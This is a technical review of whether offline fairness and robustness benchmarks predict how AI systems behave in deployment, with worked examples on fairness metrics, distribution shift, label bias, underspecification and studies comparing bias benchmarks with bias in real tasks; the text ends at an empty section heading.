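# Whether offline fairness and robustness benchmarks predict deployment readiness of AI systems

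## What fairness and robustness benchmarks measure, and what a release decision needs to know

Before releasing an AI system, developers usually score it on stored test data. Fairness benchmarks measure whether errors and benefits fall evenly across groups of people. Robustness benchmarks measure how well the system maintains its performance when inputs differ from those the developers used to build and test it. Buyers use these scores to compare products, and developers cite them to justify release. How much weight the scores deserve depends on how well they predict what happens once people use the system or are subject to its decisions.

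Offline evaluation means testing a system on stored data, without letting its outputs affect anyone. For example, a hospital can run a model that predicts sepsis on last year's patient records. The hospital already knows which patients developed sepsis, so it can count the model's correct and incorrect predictions without changing anyone's treatment. A benchmark is an offline evaluation that researchers have standardized to compare systems. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) break an evaluation into a task (what the model has to do), a dataset (the test cases) and a metric (the formula that turns outputs into a number).

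### Fairness metrics

For a system that sorts people into two classes, most fairness metrics start from the confusion matrix, a table of four counts. If a hypothetical tool flags tax returns for audit, a true positive is a faulty return that the tool flags, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is a correct return that the tool flags, and a true negative is one it leaves alone. Suppose two groups have 1,000 filers each, and 200 people in group A and 400 in group B file faulty returns. The base rate, the share of a group for which the predicted condition is true, is then 20% in group A and 40% in group B.

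| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 150 | 300 |
| False negatives (FN) | 50 | 100 |
| False positives (FP) | 50 | 100 |
| True negatives (TN) | 750 | 500 |
| Selection rate = (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 6.25% | 16.7% |
| False positive share = FP / everyone | 5% | 10% |
| False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP) | 25% | 25% |

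The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool flags. The true positive rate is the share of faulty returns that it catches. Three of the metrics count the same mistake, a flag on a correct return, and differ only in the denominator. The false positive rate divides by everyone who filed correctly, the false positive share by everyone in the group, and the false discovery rate by everyone the tool flagged.

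Whether this tool looks fair depends on the denominator. Among people who filed correctly, those in group B are 2.7 times as likely to be audited as those in group A, but in each group, one flag in four is wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the usual names for the competing standards: statistical parity means equal selection rates; error rate balance means equal false positive and false negative rates; and predictive parity means that flagged people in each group are equally likely to have the condition, which amounts to equal false discovery rates. Any cell of the confusion matrix can yield a further standard, according to the catalogue *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). When base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot in general meet them all. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative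 newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that a real welfare-screening model had a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants but a higher false discovery rate for Dutch ones.

Many tools produce a score between 0 and 1 and let the user choose the cut-off. Calibration within groups is a standard for the scores themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a tool as calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who have the condition matches the score. Suppose the tax tool gives 0.75 to everyone it flags and 0.11 to everyone else. The high score is accurate in both groups, since 150 of 200 flagged people in group A and 300 of 400 in group B made errors. The low score is accurate only for the two groups combined, where 150 of the 1,400 unflagged people, or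 about 11%, made errors. The rate is 6% in group A and 17% in group B, so the tool is not calibrated within groups.

### Bias tests for language models

A language model writes open-ended text, which does not sort neatly into four cells. Researchers have built other tests for it.

The earliest ones looked at word representations. Language systems of the 2010s stored each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts received vectors pointing in similar directions. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures whether some words sit closer to "he" than to "she". Its basic quantity, for a word *w* and two attribute sets A (he, man) and B (she, woman), is

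s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B,

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The tester adds up *s* for one set of target words, such as "programmer" and "engineer", subtracts the total for another, such as "nurse" and "teacher", and checks how likely a gap of that size would be by chance. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports one of the original findings: words such as "brother" and "grandfather" lay closer to science words than their female counterparts did. No user ever sees a word vector, though, so the test concerns the inside of a model and leaves open what the model will write. Later tests moved a step nearer to output by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. One item in the benchmark CrowS-Pairs concerns the sentence "People who live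 in trailer parks are alcoholics" and a twin that mentions mansions instead.

Stereotype questions test a model's answers directly. The best-known set is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It has 58,492 multiple-choice examples covering nine categories, including age, religion, disability and race, plus two combinations of categories. In one example, a girl and a boy stay behind after a math class to talk to the teacher, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" The passage gives no grounds for an answer, so the correct choice is some version of "unknown". A second version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which makes the girl the correct choice. Other examples reverse the roles, so that the right answer goes against the stereotype. BBQ also pairs each question with its opposite ("Who is good at math?"), because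 a model might prefer the word "girl" whatever the question. It yields an accuracy score, which developers publish more often, and a separate bias score for whether answers lean toward the stereotype.

In a name-swapping test, the researcher changes only a marker of group membership in a text, such as a name or pronoun, and compares the outputs. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes versions in which a second model compares the two outputs for tone, level of detail and the actions they attribute to the person. Lum and colleagues mention a study of text summarizers in which researchers replaced a name typical of one nationality with a name typical of another in descriptions of people. The method works better than a quiz for realistic tasks, such as writing letters of recommendation. It detects only differences that the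 swapped word causes, though a text can reveal a person's background in many other ways.

### Robustness tests

Robustness tests compare a system's performance on in-distribution data, which comes from the same source as the training data, with its performance on changed, or out-of-distribution, data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use.

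Software can easily produce a shift by damaging the inputs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used 38 artificial corruptions of photographs, including noise, motion blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression. The tester knows exactly what changed and by how much. Adversarial inputs are also artificial, but they are designed to make the model fail. A common procedure repeatedly calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error and makes that change, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. One limit used in the paper was 2 brightness steps out of 255. Success against such inputs matters most where attackers exist, and is a weaker guide to how the model will handle accidental changes in the inputs.

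Natural shift benchmarks use new, unaltered examples of the same task, collected in another way or at another time. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, these include ImageNetV2, which repeats the original procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one particular older model got wrong. Natural shifts resemble deployment more closely than corruptions do, but nobody can list everything that changed.

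Robustness and accuracy are separate quantities. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust in the everyday sense because its accuracy drops less, but the second is still more accurate on the shifted data. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit a trend β through many ordinary models, where β(x) is the expected accuracy on shifted data of a model that scores x on standard data. They define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus β(x), so a model on the trend scores zero regardless of its accuracy.

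A common test for language models is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same, but it often changes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted benchmark scores. The usual margin of error is computed from the number of questions, so it leaves out the error that comes from testing only one wording.

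Worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest, is relevant to both robustness and fairness. The tax tool classifies 90% of group A correctly and 80% of group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 80%. If group B made up a tenth of the population, overall accuracy would be 89%, and reporting only that number would hide most of the gap between the groups.

### A model and the system around it

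All of these metrics describe a model, or a model with a fixed cut-off. People encounter the model as part of a system that also includes its users, the cut-off somebody chose, the instructions and filters around the model, and a procedure for acting on the output. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that in medicine and criminal justice, the algorithm's estimate is typically one input to a human expert's decision.

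The added parts can change who suffers from errors. Suppose the tax tool mistakenly flags 50 returns in group A and 100 in group B, and a clerk who reviews every flag clears half of the mistaken ones in group A but only a quarter in group B. That leaves 25 wrongful audits in group A and 75 in group B. The model's false positive rate was twice as high for group B as for group A, but the whole system's is three times as high. A more careful clerk could just as easily have removed the gap. Retesting the model alone would not reveal either change.

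The effect of a false positive also depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova contrasts risk scores that lead to harsher penalties with a US federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which officials use to direct help to people at high risk of reoffending. A person wrongly rated high risk loses liberty in the first case and may receive unneeded support in the second. She concludes that an instrument can meet a chosen fairness criterion and still have a disproportionate effect on one group, "depending on how and where it is used".

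### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of test validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is how well its scores predict the outcome of interest. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes that outcome to be performance in real-world deployment.

Truong and colleagues argue that to measure unfairness, a test designer must decide what the harm or benefit is, which personal characteristics should make no difference to it, and which ones may justify a difference. Designers often skip this step. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmarks that came with a definition of what they measured, 47.8% used a contested one. Only 53.4% of the articles offered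 any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected scores for 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. A benchmark that measures bias should rank models more like other bias benchmarks than like reasoning benchmarks. But for accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, the average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the average correlation with bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The result held for older and newer models separately. One possible reason is that careless reading, as well as bias, could lead a model to give a stereotyped answer when the passage supports no answer. Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's race and gender versions ranked models far more alike than two different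 benchmarks of gender bias did, so a test's format seems to affect the rankings more than the type of bias it is meant to measure.

These correlations are limited evidence. Bias may be several things rather than one, so two sound bias tests could disagree. The analysis also did not control for general ability, which raises scores on most benchmarks, and a gap of 0.15 is modest. BBQ may still carry some information about stereotyping, but a rise in BBQ accuracy from one model to the next is weak evidence that the newer model is less prejudiced. BBQ accuracy was the only benchmark result on bias that accompanied the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

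A test can have either kind of validity without the other. A test that measures only stereotyping may predict nothing about a product whose users never raise the subject. Lum and colleagues make a related point about BBQ, noting that hardly anyone would ask a model to guess whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at math outside research. A bias test that mostly measures reasoning might still predict complaints if careless reading causes most of them. Predictive validity therefore needs its own evidence, which comes from comparing scores with later outcomes.

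The standard statistical argument for benchmarks supports an inference from the test items to unseen items sampled at random from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats even this inference as needing further assumptions. The inputs users give a deployed system are not a random sample from the benchmark's source, so the argument does not supply the evidence a release decision needs.

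### Ranking, direction and frequency

To say that a benchmark "predicts" performance in use can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

"Predict" can mean that the benchmark ranks systems correctly. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know which will do better on its own patients, and any test that ranks them correctly is enough for that choice. For example, two hypothetical image classifiers score 90% and 80% on a standard test, and 76% and 75% on shifted data. The standard test ranks them correctly but overstates the better model's accuracy on shifted data by 14 percentage points.

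It can also mean that the benchmark shows whether a harm will rise or fall. A developer who has retrained a model to reduce stereotyping, for example, needs to know whether a better bias score means less harm. A benchmark that ranks different models correctly may still not show this. Greater capability may both raise models' scores and reduce the harm they do, whereas practice on questions like those in the test can raise one model's score without changing its behavior elsewhere. Direction also matters when a system replaces people. The tax office needs to know whether wrongful audits will go up or down compared with selection by clerks, but there are usually no benchmark scores for the clerks.

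In its most demanding sense, predicting harm means forecasting how often it will occur. A change in the base rate alone can make such a forecast wrong. Suppose a tool catches 75% of faulty tax returns and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, both in testing and in use. If half the returns in the test set are faulty, 12% of the tool's flags there are wrong, but in a population where 2% are faulty, 87% are wrong. Rare failures are also easy to miss in testing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding none, yet a million conversations a day would include about 100. A test of 1,000 items with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, and only if the items resemble real use.

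Deployment readiness means having enough evidence that a system, used as intended in a given place, will perform acceptably and not cause unacceptable harm. Whether harm is acceptable depends partly on how often it occurs, so a release decision needs an estimate of that frequency, broken down by group and severity. The estimate can be rough, and an upper bound is enough if it is safely below the limit that the people responsible have set. Ranking systems against each other cannot by itself justify release, because the best of five candidates may still be too harmful to use. If the system would replace an existing practice, the decision also needs evidence of whether it does better or worse than that practice, though doing better is not enough if the practice is itself unacceptable.

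The tax office therefore needs to know how many people in each group who filed correctly would still be audited over a year, both under the present procedure and with the model, once clerks have reviewed its flags. The confusion matrix gives the model's error rates on old returns, but not how clerks will treat a flag or what next year's returns will look like.

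## What theory says an offline score can guarantee

The tax office can use a tool's error rates on last year's tax returns to forecast next year's error rates only if it assumes that certain things will stay the same. Simple algebra shows which scores depend on which assumptions, and why the fairness standards conflict when base rates differ.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. A tool with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR correctly flags TPR × p × N of them and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so

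FPR × (1 − p) = TPR × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the formula on which Chouldechova bases her result:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool or human judge. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the base rate is 30% in one group and 10% in another. In both groups, the tool catches 60% of the people who have the condition, and 60% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 people in the first group, it flags 180 of the 300 with the condition and 120 of the 700 without it, a false positive rate of about 17%. Among 1,000 people in the second group, it flags 60 of the 100 with the condition and 40 of the 900 without it, a false positive rate of about 4%.

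The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score met predictive parity, meaning that its precision was equal for both groups. Both findings were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

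A developer can choose which equality to give up, but the consequences vary. Chouldechova calculates that to equalize both precision and false positive rates, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Letting precision differ slightly between the groups, for example by using a separate cut-off for each, allows a much wider range of error rates, and she thinks this may be better in some cases.

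She also works out when a gap in false positive rates becomes a gap in harm. Suppose a high-risk rating always adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then 12 months times the difference in false positive rates. With rates of 17% and 4%, that is about a month and a half. The calculation assumes that judges follow the score mechanically.

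Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They start from calibration within groups and add two conditions: people who have the condition should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. Call these averages y and x. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people with the condition, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranged, this is

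x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If two groups share the same x and y but have different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction.

The conflict therefore disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the version with a cut-off, it also disappears if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some cases, because the false positive rate is then zero in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. With base rates of 10% and 11%, the false positive rates in the worked example would be 4.4% and 4.9%, a gap that few people would object to. The theorem also does not apply to someone who wants only one of the standards, and it does not help in choosing one.

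### Which scores survive a shift

Let X stand for the inputs a model receives and Y for the outcome it predicts. Statisticians distinguish three simple kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of the outcome for any given input does not. The tax office might receive more returns from self-employed people, for example, while a return with given entries is as likely to be faulty as before. In label shift, the base rate of the outcome changes, but the mix of inputs stays the same among people with the outcome and among people without it. In concept shift, the chance of the outcome for a given input changes, as when a new law disallows a common deduction. The table assumes that the model and cut-off stay fixed and that each kind of shift happens alone, within each group.

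| What changes | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Calibration within groups, if the score was right for every combination of inputs | Selection rate, true and false positive rates, precision |
| Base rate (label shift) | True and false positive rates, and so error rate balance | Selection rate, precision, calibration |
| Link from inputs to outcome (concept shift) | Selection rate, and so statistical parity | True and false positive rates, precision, calibration |

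The condition on calibration under covariate shift is strong. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.3 to both shopkeepers and farmers, when the true rates are 20% and 40%. The score is right on average if there are equal numbers of each, but it will be too low if most of next year's filers are farmers. Under concept shift, selection rates stay the same because the model receives the same inputs and flags the same people, but they don't measure whether the flags are correct.

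Under label shift, precision falls when the base rate falls, as in the earlier example of faulty tax returns. A tool with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has a precision of 89% at a base rate of 50%. At a base rate of 7%, it correctly flags 56 people in 1,000 and wrongly flags 93, so its precision is only about 38%.

A balanced test set can hide the conflict between fairness standards. Suppose a developer tests the same tool on data in which half the people in each group have the condition. The tool has equal error rates and 89% precision in both groups, so it meets both error rate balance and predictive parity. In the population, the base rate is 50% in one group and 7% in the other. The error rates remain equal, but most of the flags in the low-rate group are wrong.

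Sometimes only the relative sizes of the groups change. Each group's score then stays the same and only the overall average changes, which is a good reason to report results by group. Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. Researchers have measured the resulting changes in fairness by testing medical models at new hospitals.

A small shift in the data can also reverse the effect of an attempt to make a model fairer. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, using the Adult Census dataset, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They fitted causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and found different graphs that matched the data equally well. In one, gender influenced occupation, and in another, occupation influenced gender. They then generated data from each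 graph and trained models with some inputs left out. With the first graph, leaving out working hours and marital status widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by 0.15. With the second, leaving out inputs narrowed the gap every time, by as much as 0.13. Two common methods that adjust a model's outputs after training also gave inconsistent results in most cases. Because the researchers searched for failures in simulated data, their results cannot show how often such failures happen in practice.

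### Why equal performance can mislead

Groups can differ from each other in the same ways that a test population differs from a later one. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) drew causal graphs for six such differences and examined how the best possible model would perform under each. This model gives everyone the true probability of the outcome given the available data. Even so, it is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of the six cases. Its error rates are guaranteed to be equal only under label shift, and only if it does not use group membership.

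Suppose an illness is easy to recognize in group A, where each patient's probability of having it, given the recorded symptoms, is either 5% or 95%. In group B the symptoms are ambiguous, and the probabilities are 40% or 60%. The best possible classifier is right 95% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. No other model using the same data can do better in group B, so a developer could equalize accuracy only by making more mistakes in group A. Better data on group B might narrow the gap.

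A model can also have equal accuracy across groups and still make avoidable errors in one of them. If the data would allow at most 80% accuracy in group A and 95% in group B, a model with 80% accuracy in both passes a test of equal accuracy but is 15 percentage points below what is achievable in group B.

Pfohl and colleagues also recommend reweighting the whole population to match a group on a chosen variable, such as the inputs, and then comparing performance again. If the gap disappears, the different mix of inputs accounts for it. They tried this on US census data with two models. For the model that predicted incomes above $50,000, the mix of inputs accounted for much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. For the model that predicted enrolment in public health insurance, the mix of inputs generally did not explain the difference, and adding race and ethnicity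 to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that under covariate shift, even a very bad model shows no gap after reweighting if it ignores group membership, because it treats people with the same inputs equally badly. The evaluator therefore still needs to find out whether a better model is possible, which this comparison doesn't show. The paper's analysis also assumes that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, but whether it does depends on how people use the predictions.

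### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

So far we have assumed that the outcomes in the test data are correct. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. The standard example is a US health algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs over the next year, as a proxy for need.

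Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995, so the algorithm looked fair as a forecast of costs. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year because they received less care, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimated their needs. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected automatically, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

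Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had a separate measure of health. More testing against cost data could not have revealed it. When they trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model that predicted costs and 26.7% in one that predicted chronic conditions. Doctors could also decide whom to enrol, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

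Label bias can make the better of two models look worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding the neighborhood to a model raises that person's risk score, which improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of crime.

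Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a synthetic version of the health data. They trained two models to predict costs, one using only current health and the other also using past costs and demographic details. The simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, at every program size. However, extra information generally helps if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise.

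Outcomes can also be missing. A tax office knows for certain whether a return was faulty only if it audited the return, and a bank learns whether people repay loans only if it lends to them. One response is to count every undetected case as negative. Chouldechova warns that this could distort findings about COMPAS, since US police at the time solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

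Suppose a tool treats two groups of 1,000 filers identically. In each group, it flags 160 of the 200 faulty returns and 80 of the 800 correct ones. Past auditors found every faulty return in group A but only half of those in group B, and the records list the rest as correct. According to these records, the false positive rate is 10% in group A and 18% in group B, and precision is 67% in group A and 33% in group B. The tool appears biased against group B, although the difference comes entirely from the audits. Other patterns of detection could make a biased tool look fair.

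The other response is to leave out everyone whose outcome is unknown, which can cause selection bias. Pfohl and colleagues showed that the best model for the selected people also suits the rest if selection depended only on information that the model receives. A tax office's audit data would meet this condition if the office chose returns using only the entries given to the model. If inspectors also followed hunches that were often right, selection would depend partly on the outcome itself. A model could then be well calibrated for audited returns and wrong about the others, by different amounts in different groups. Auditors cannot tell from the audited returns alone which situation applies. One remedy is to audit some returns at random.

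### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Even perfect labels may not be enough to identify the right model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training.

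They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early data, not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days, so both fit the first weeks equally well. Yet the standard equations imply that about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second.

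D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. Their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences on the standard test did little to predict which models would do better on the pixelated images.

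Fairness also varied among models with similar scores. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to judge whether two sentences had similar meanings, and scores on that task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They also measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men, and compared this with the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The evidence from medicine was more mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. For ten models that classified skin conditions, the differences between models within most skin types could have been due to chance.

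These models are old, and the language models had only 340 million parameters, so current systems may vary more or less. When models differ widely in standard accuracy, the more accurate ones also tend to do better on shifted data, so standard accuracy can still help predict robustness. It helps little with the models D'Amour and colleagues compared, whose standard accuracy was almost the same. A developer who retrains a model should therefore repeat the robustness and fairness tests, even if the code, data and main score have not changed.

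### How much a clean test says about rare harms

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction q of cases and that failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n test cases is (1 − q)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is q ≈ 3/n for large n. A test of 3,000 cases with no failures gives a bound of 0.1%. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 cases with no failures.

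The bounds for small groups are much weaker. If 200 of the 3,000 cases concern a minority group and none of them fails, the bound on that group's failure rate is 1.5%, or 15 times the bound for the whole test. Failure rates could therefore differ greatly between groups even if the test finds no failures in any of them. Checking many groups also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong, because each has a 5% chance of being too low. For 20 groups, a standard correction that keeps the chance of any such mistake below 5% raises each bound to about 6/n, or 3% for a group of 200.

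The cases also have to be independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and produces 30 versions of each by changing names and wording, the versions of a scenario may all pass or fail together. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to one with 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The bound also doubles if the people or software grading the outputs notice only half of the failures. The same arithmetic determines how large a live test has to be.

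### When an offline score does carry over

The expected harm per use is the average harm over all the inputs that the system receives. An offline test gives a sound estimate of it under these assumptions:

- The test cases are a random sample of the inputs in use, or the evaluator knows how the two differ and can correct for it.
- The link between inputs and outcomes stays the same.
- The recorded outcome is the one that matters, and any gaps in the records depend only on information that the evaluator has.
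- The developer tests the trained model that will be released, with the same cut-off and the same procedure for acting on its outputs.
- The system's outputs do not change the later inputs, or people's behavior, in ways that the test leaves out.
- Each group has enough independent cases for the precision that the decision requires.

A score can still be useful when the population changes in a known way. Under label shift, the evaluator can put the new base rate into the formula for false positive rates and solve for precision. Under covariate shift, the evaluator can give more weight to test cases that resemble the new inputs, but this works only if the test set includes cases like each kind of new input.

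Some of the assumptions are easier to check before release than others. The tax office can compare the entries on new returns with those in the test set as soon as the returns arrive. It needs new audits to detect a changed link between inputs and outcomes, and a second measure of the outcome to detect label bias. How users will respond to the system is the hardest to learn from stored data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programs for unemployed people. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even very accurate recommendations would have changed little.

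## Experiments comparing bias benchmarks with bias in realistic tasks

Researchers can test whether a bias benchmark predicts bias elsewhere by giving the same models both the benchmark and a task closer to real use, then checking whether the models that do badly on one also do badly on the other. They usually summarize the result as a correlation, which is 1 if the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

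### Word associations and the systems built on them

An early comparison examined the Word Embedding Association Test, which researchers were using to show that they had removed bias from word vectors. They assumed that software built on those vectors would then be fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2020).

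The researchers built two kinds of system on top of word vectors. One was a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured its bias as the gap in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype about jobs and sentences that go against it. The other system detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and they measured its bias as the gap in performance between tweets aimed at different groups. They then made the vectors more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving finished vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they measured both the association score and the system's bias.

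Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no relationship between the association score and bias in the finished system that held for all tasks and languages. In coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive for vectors trained with word2vec but absent for those trained with fastText. In English hate-speech detection, the association score and the gap in true positive rates tended to rise together when the researchers adjusted the vectors after training, and to move in opposite directions when they changed the training text. For gender bias in Spanish, they found no positive correlation under any condition. A developer who had lowered the association score therefore could not assume that the finished system had become less biased.

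In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) later examined whether the two tests had been measuring the same bias, using language models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. Their internal measure of bias was how easily a second program could extract gender from the model's representation of a text. When they computed this measure on the biographies, it accounted for 57% of the variation between models in one fairness gap (r² = 0.567, where r is the correlation). When they computed it on WinoBias, a set of sentences about pronouns and jobs, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the same gap across the same models (r² = 0.025).

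Orgad and Belinkov also changed the mix of people in the test data without changing the model. They measured the correlation across occupations between the gender gap in precision and the share of women in each occupation in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set. On versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, it was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on how they balanced the data. Balancing the test set changed the base rates, which affect precision.

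Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with better-matched tests. One of the original association tests compared words for men and women with words for math and the arts, whereas the coreference test was about jobs. Katô and Miyao took the job titles and pronouns for the association test from the coreference test. Across 45 sets of word vectors, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original word lists. For hate speech, matching the words did not help much, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the associations of single words do little to predict how a detector will treat the whole tweet.

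The coreference result shows that an association test can be informative when it closely matches the task. However, Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to choose which vectors to make more or less biased, which would tend to move both scores together. Vectors with an association score of zero still produced a coreference system with a gap of around 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate. A developer could use the association score to rank sets of vectors for coreference, but not to certify that a system is unbiased.

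Newer language models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so the tester has more choices to make. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that many bias metrics for these models were incompatible with one another. The results depended heavily on the sentence templates, the word lists and how the tester extracted the vectors. The researchers recommended measuring bias in the tasks people use the models for.

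### Bedtime stories, personas and language exercises

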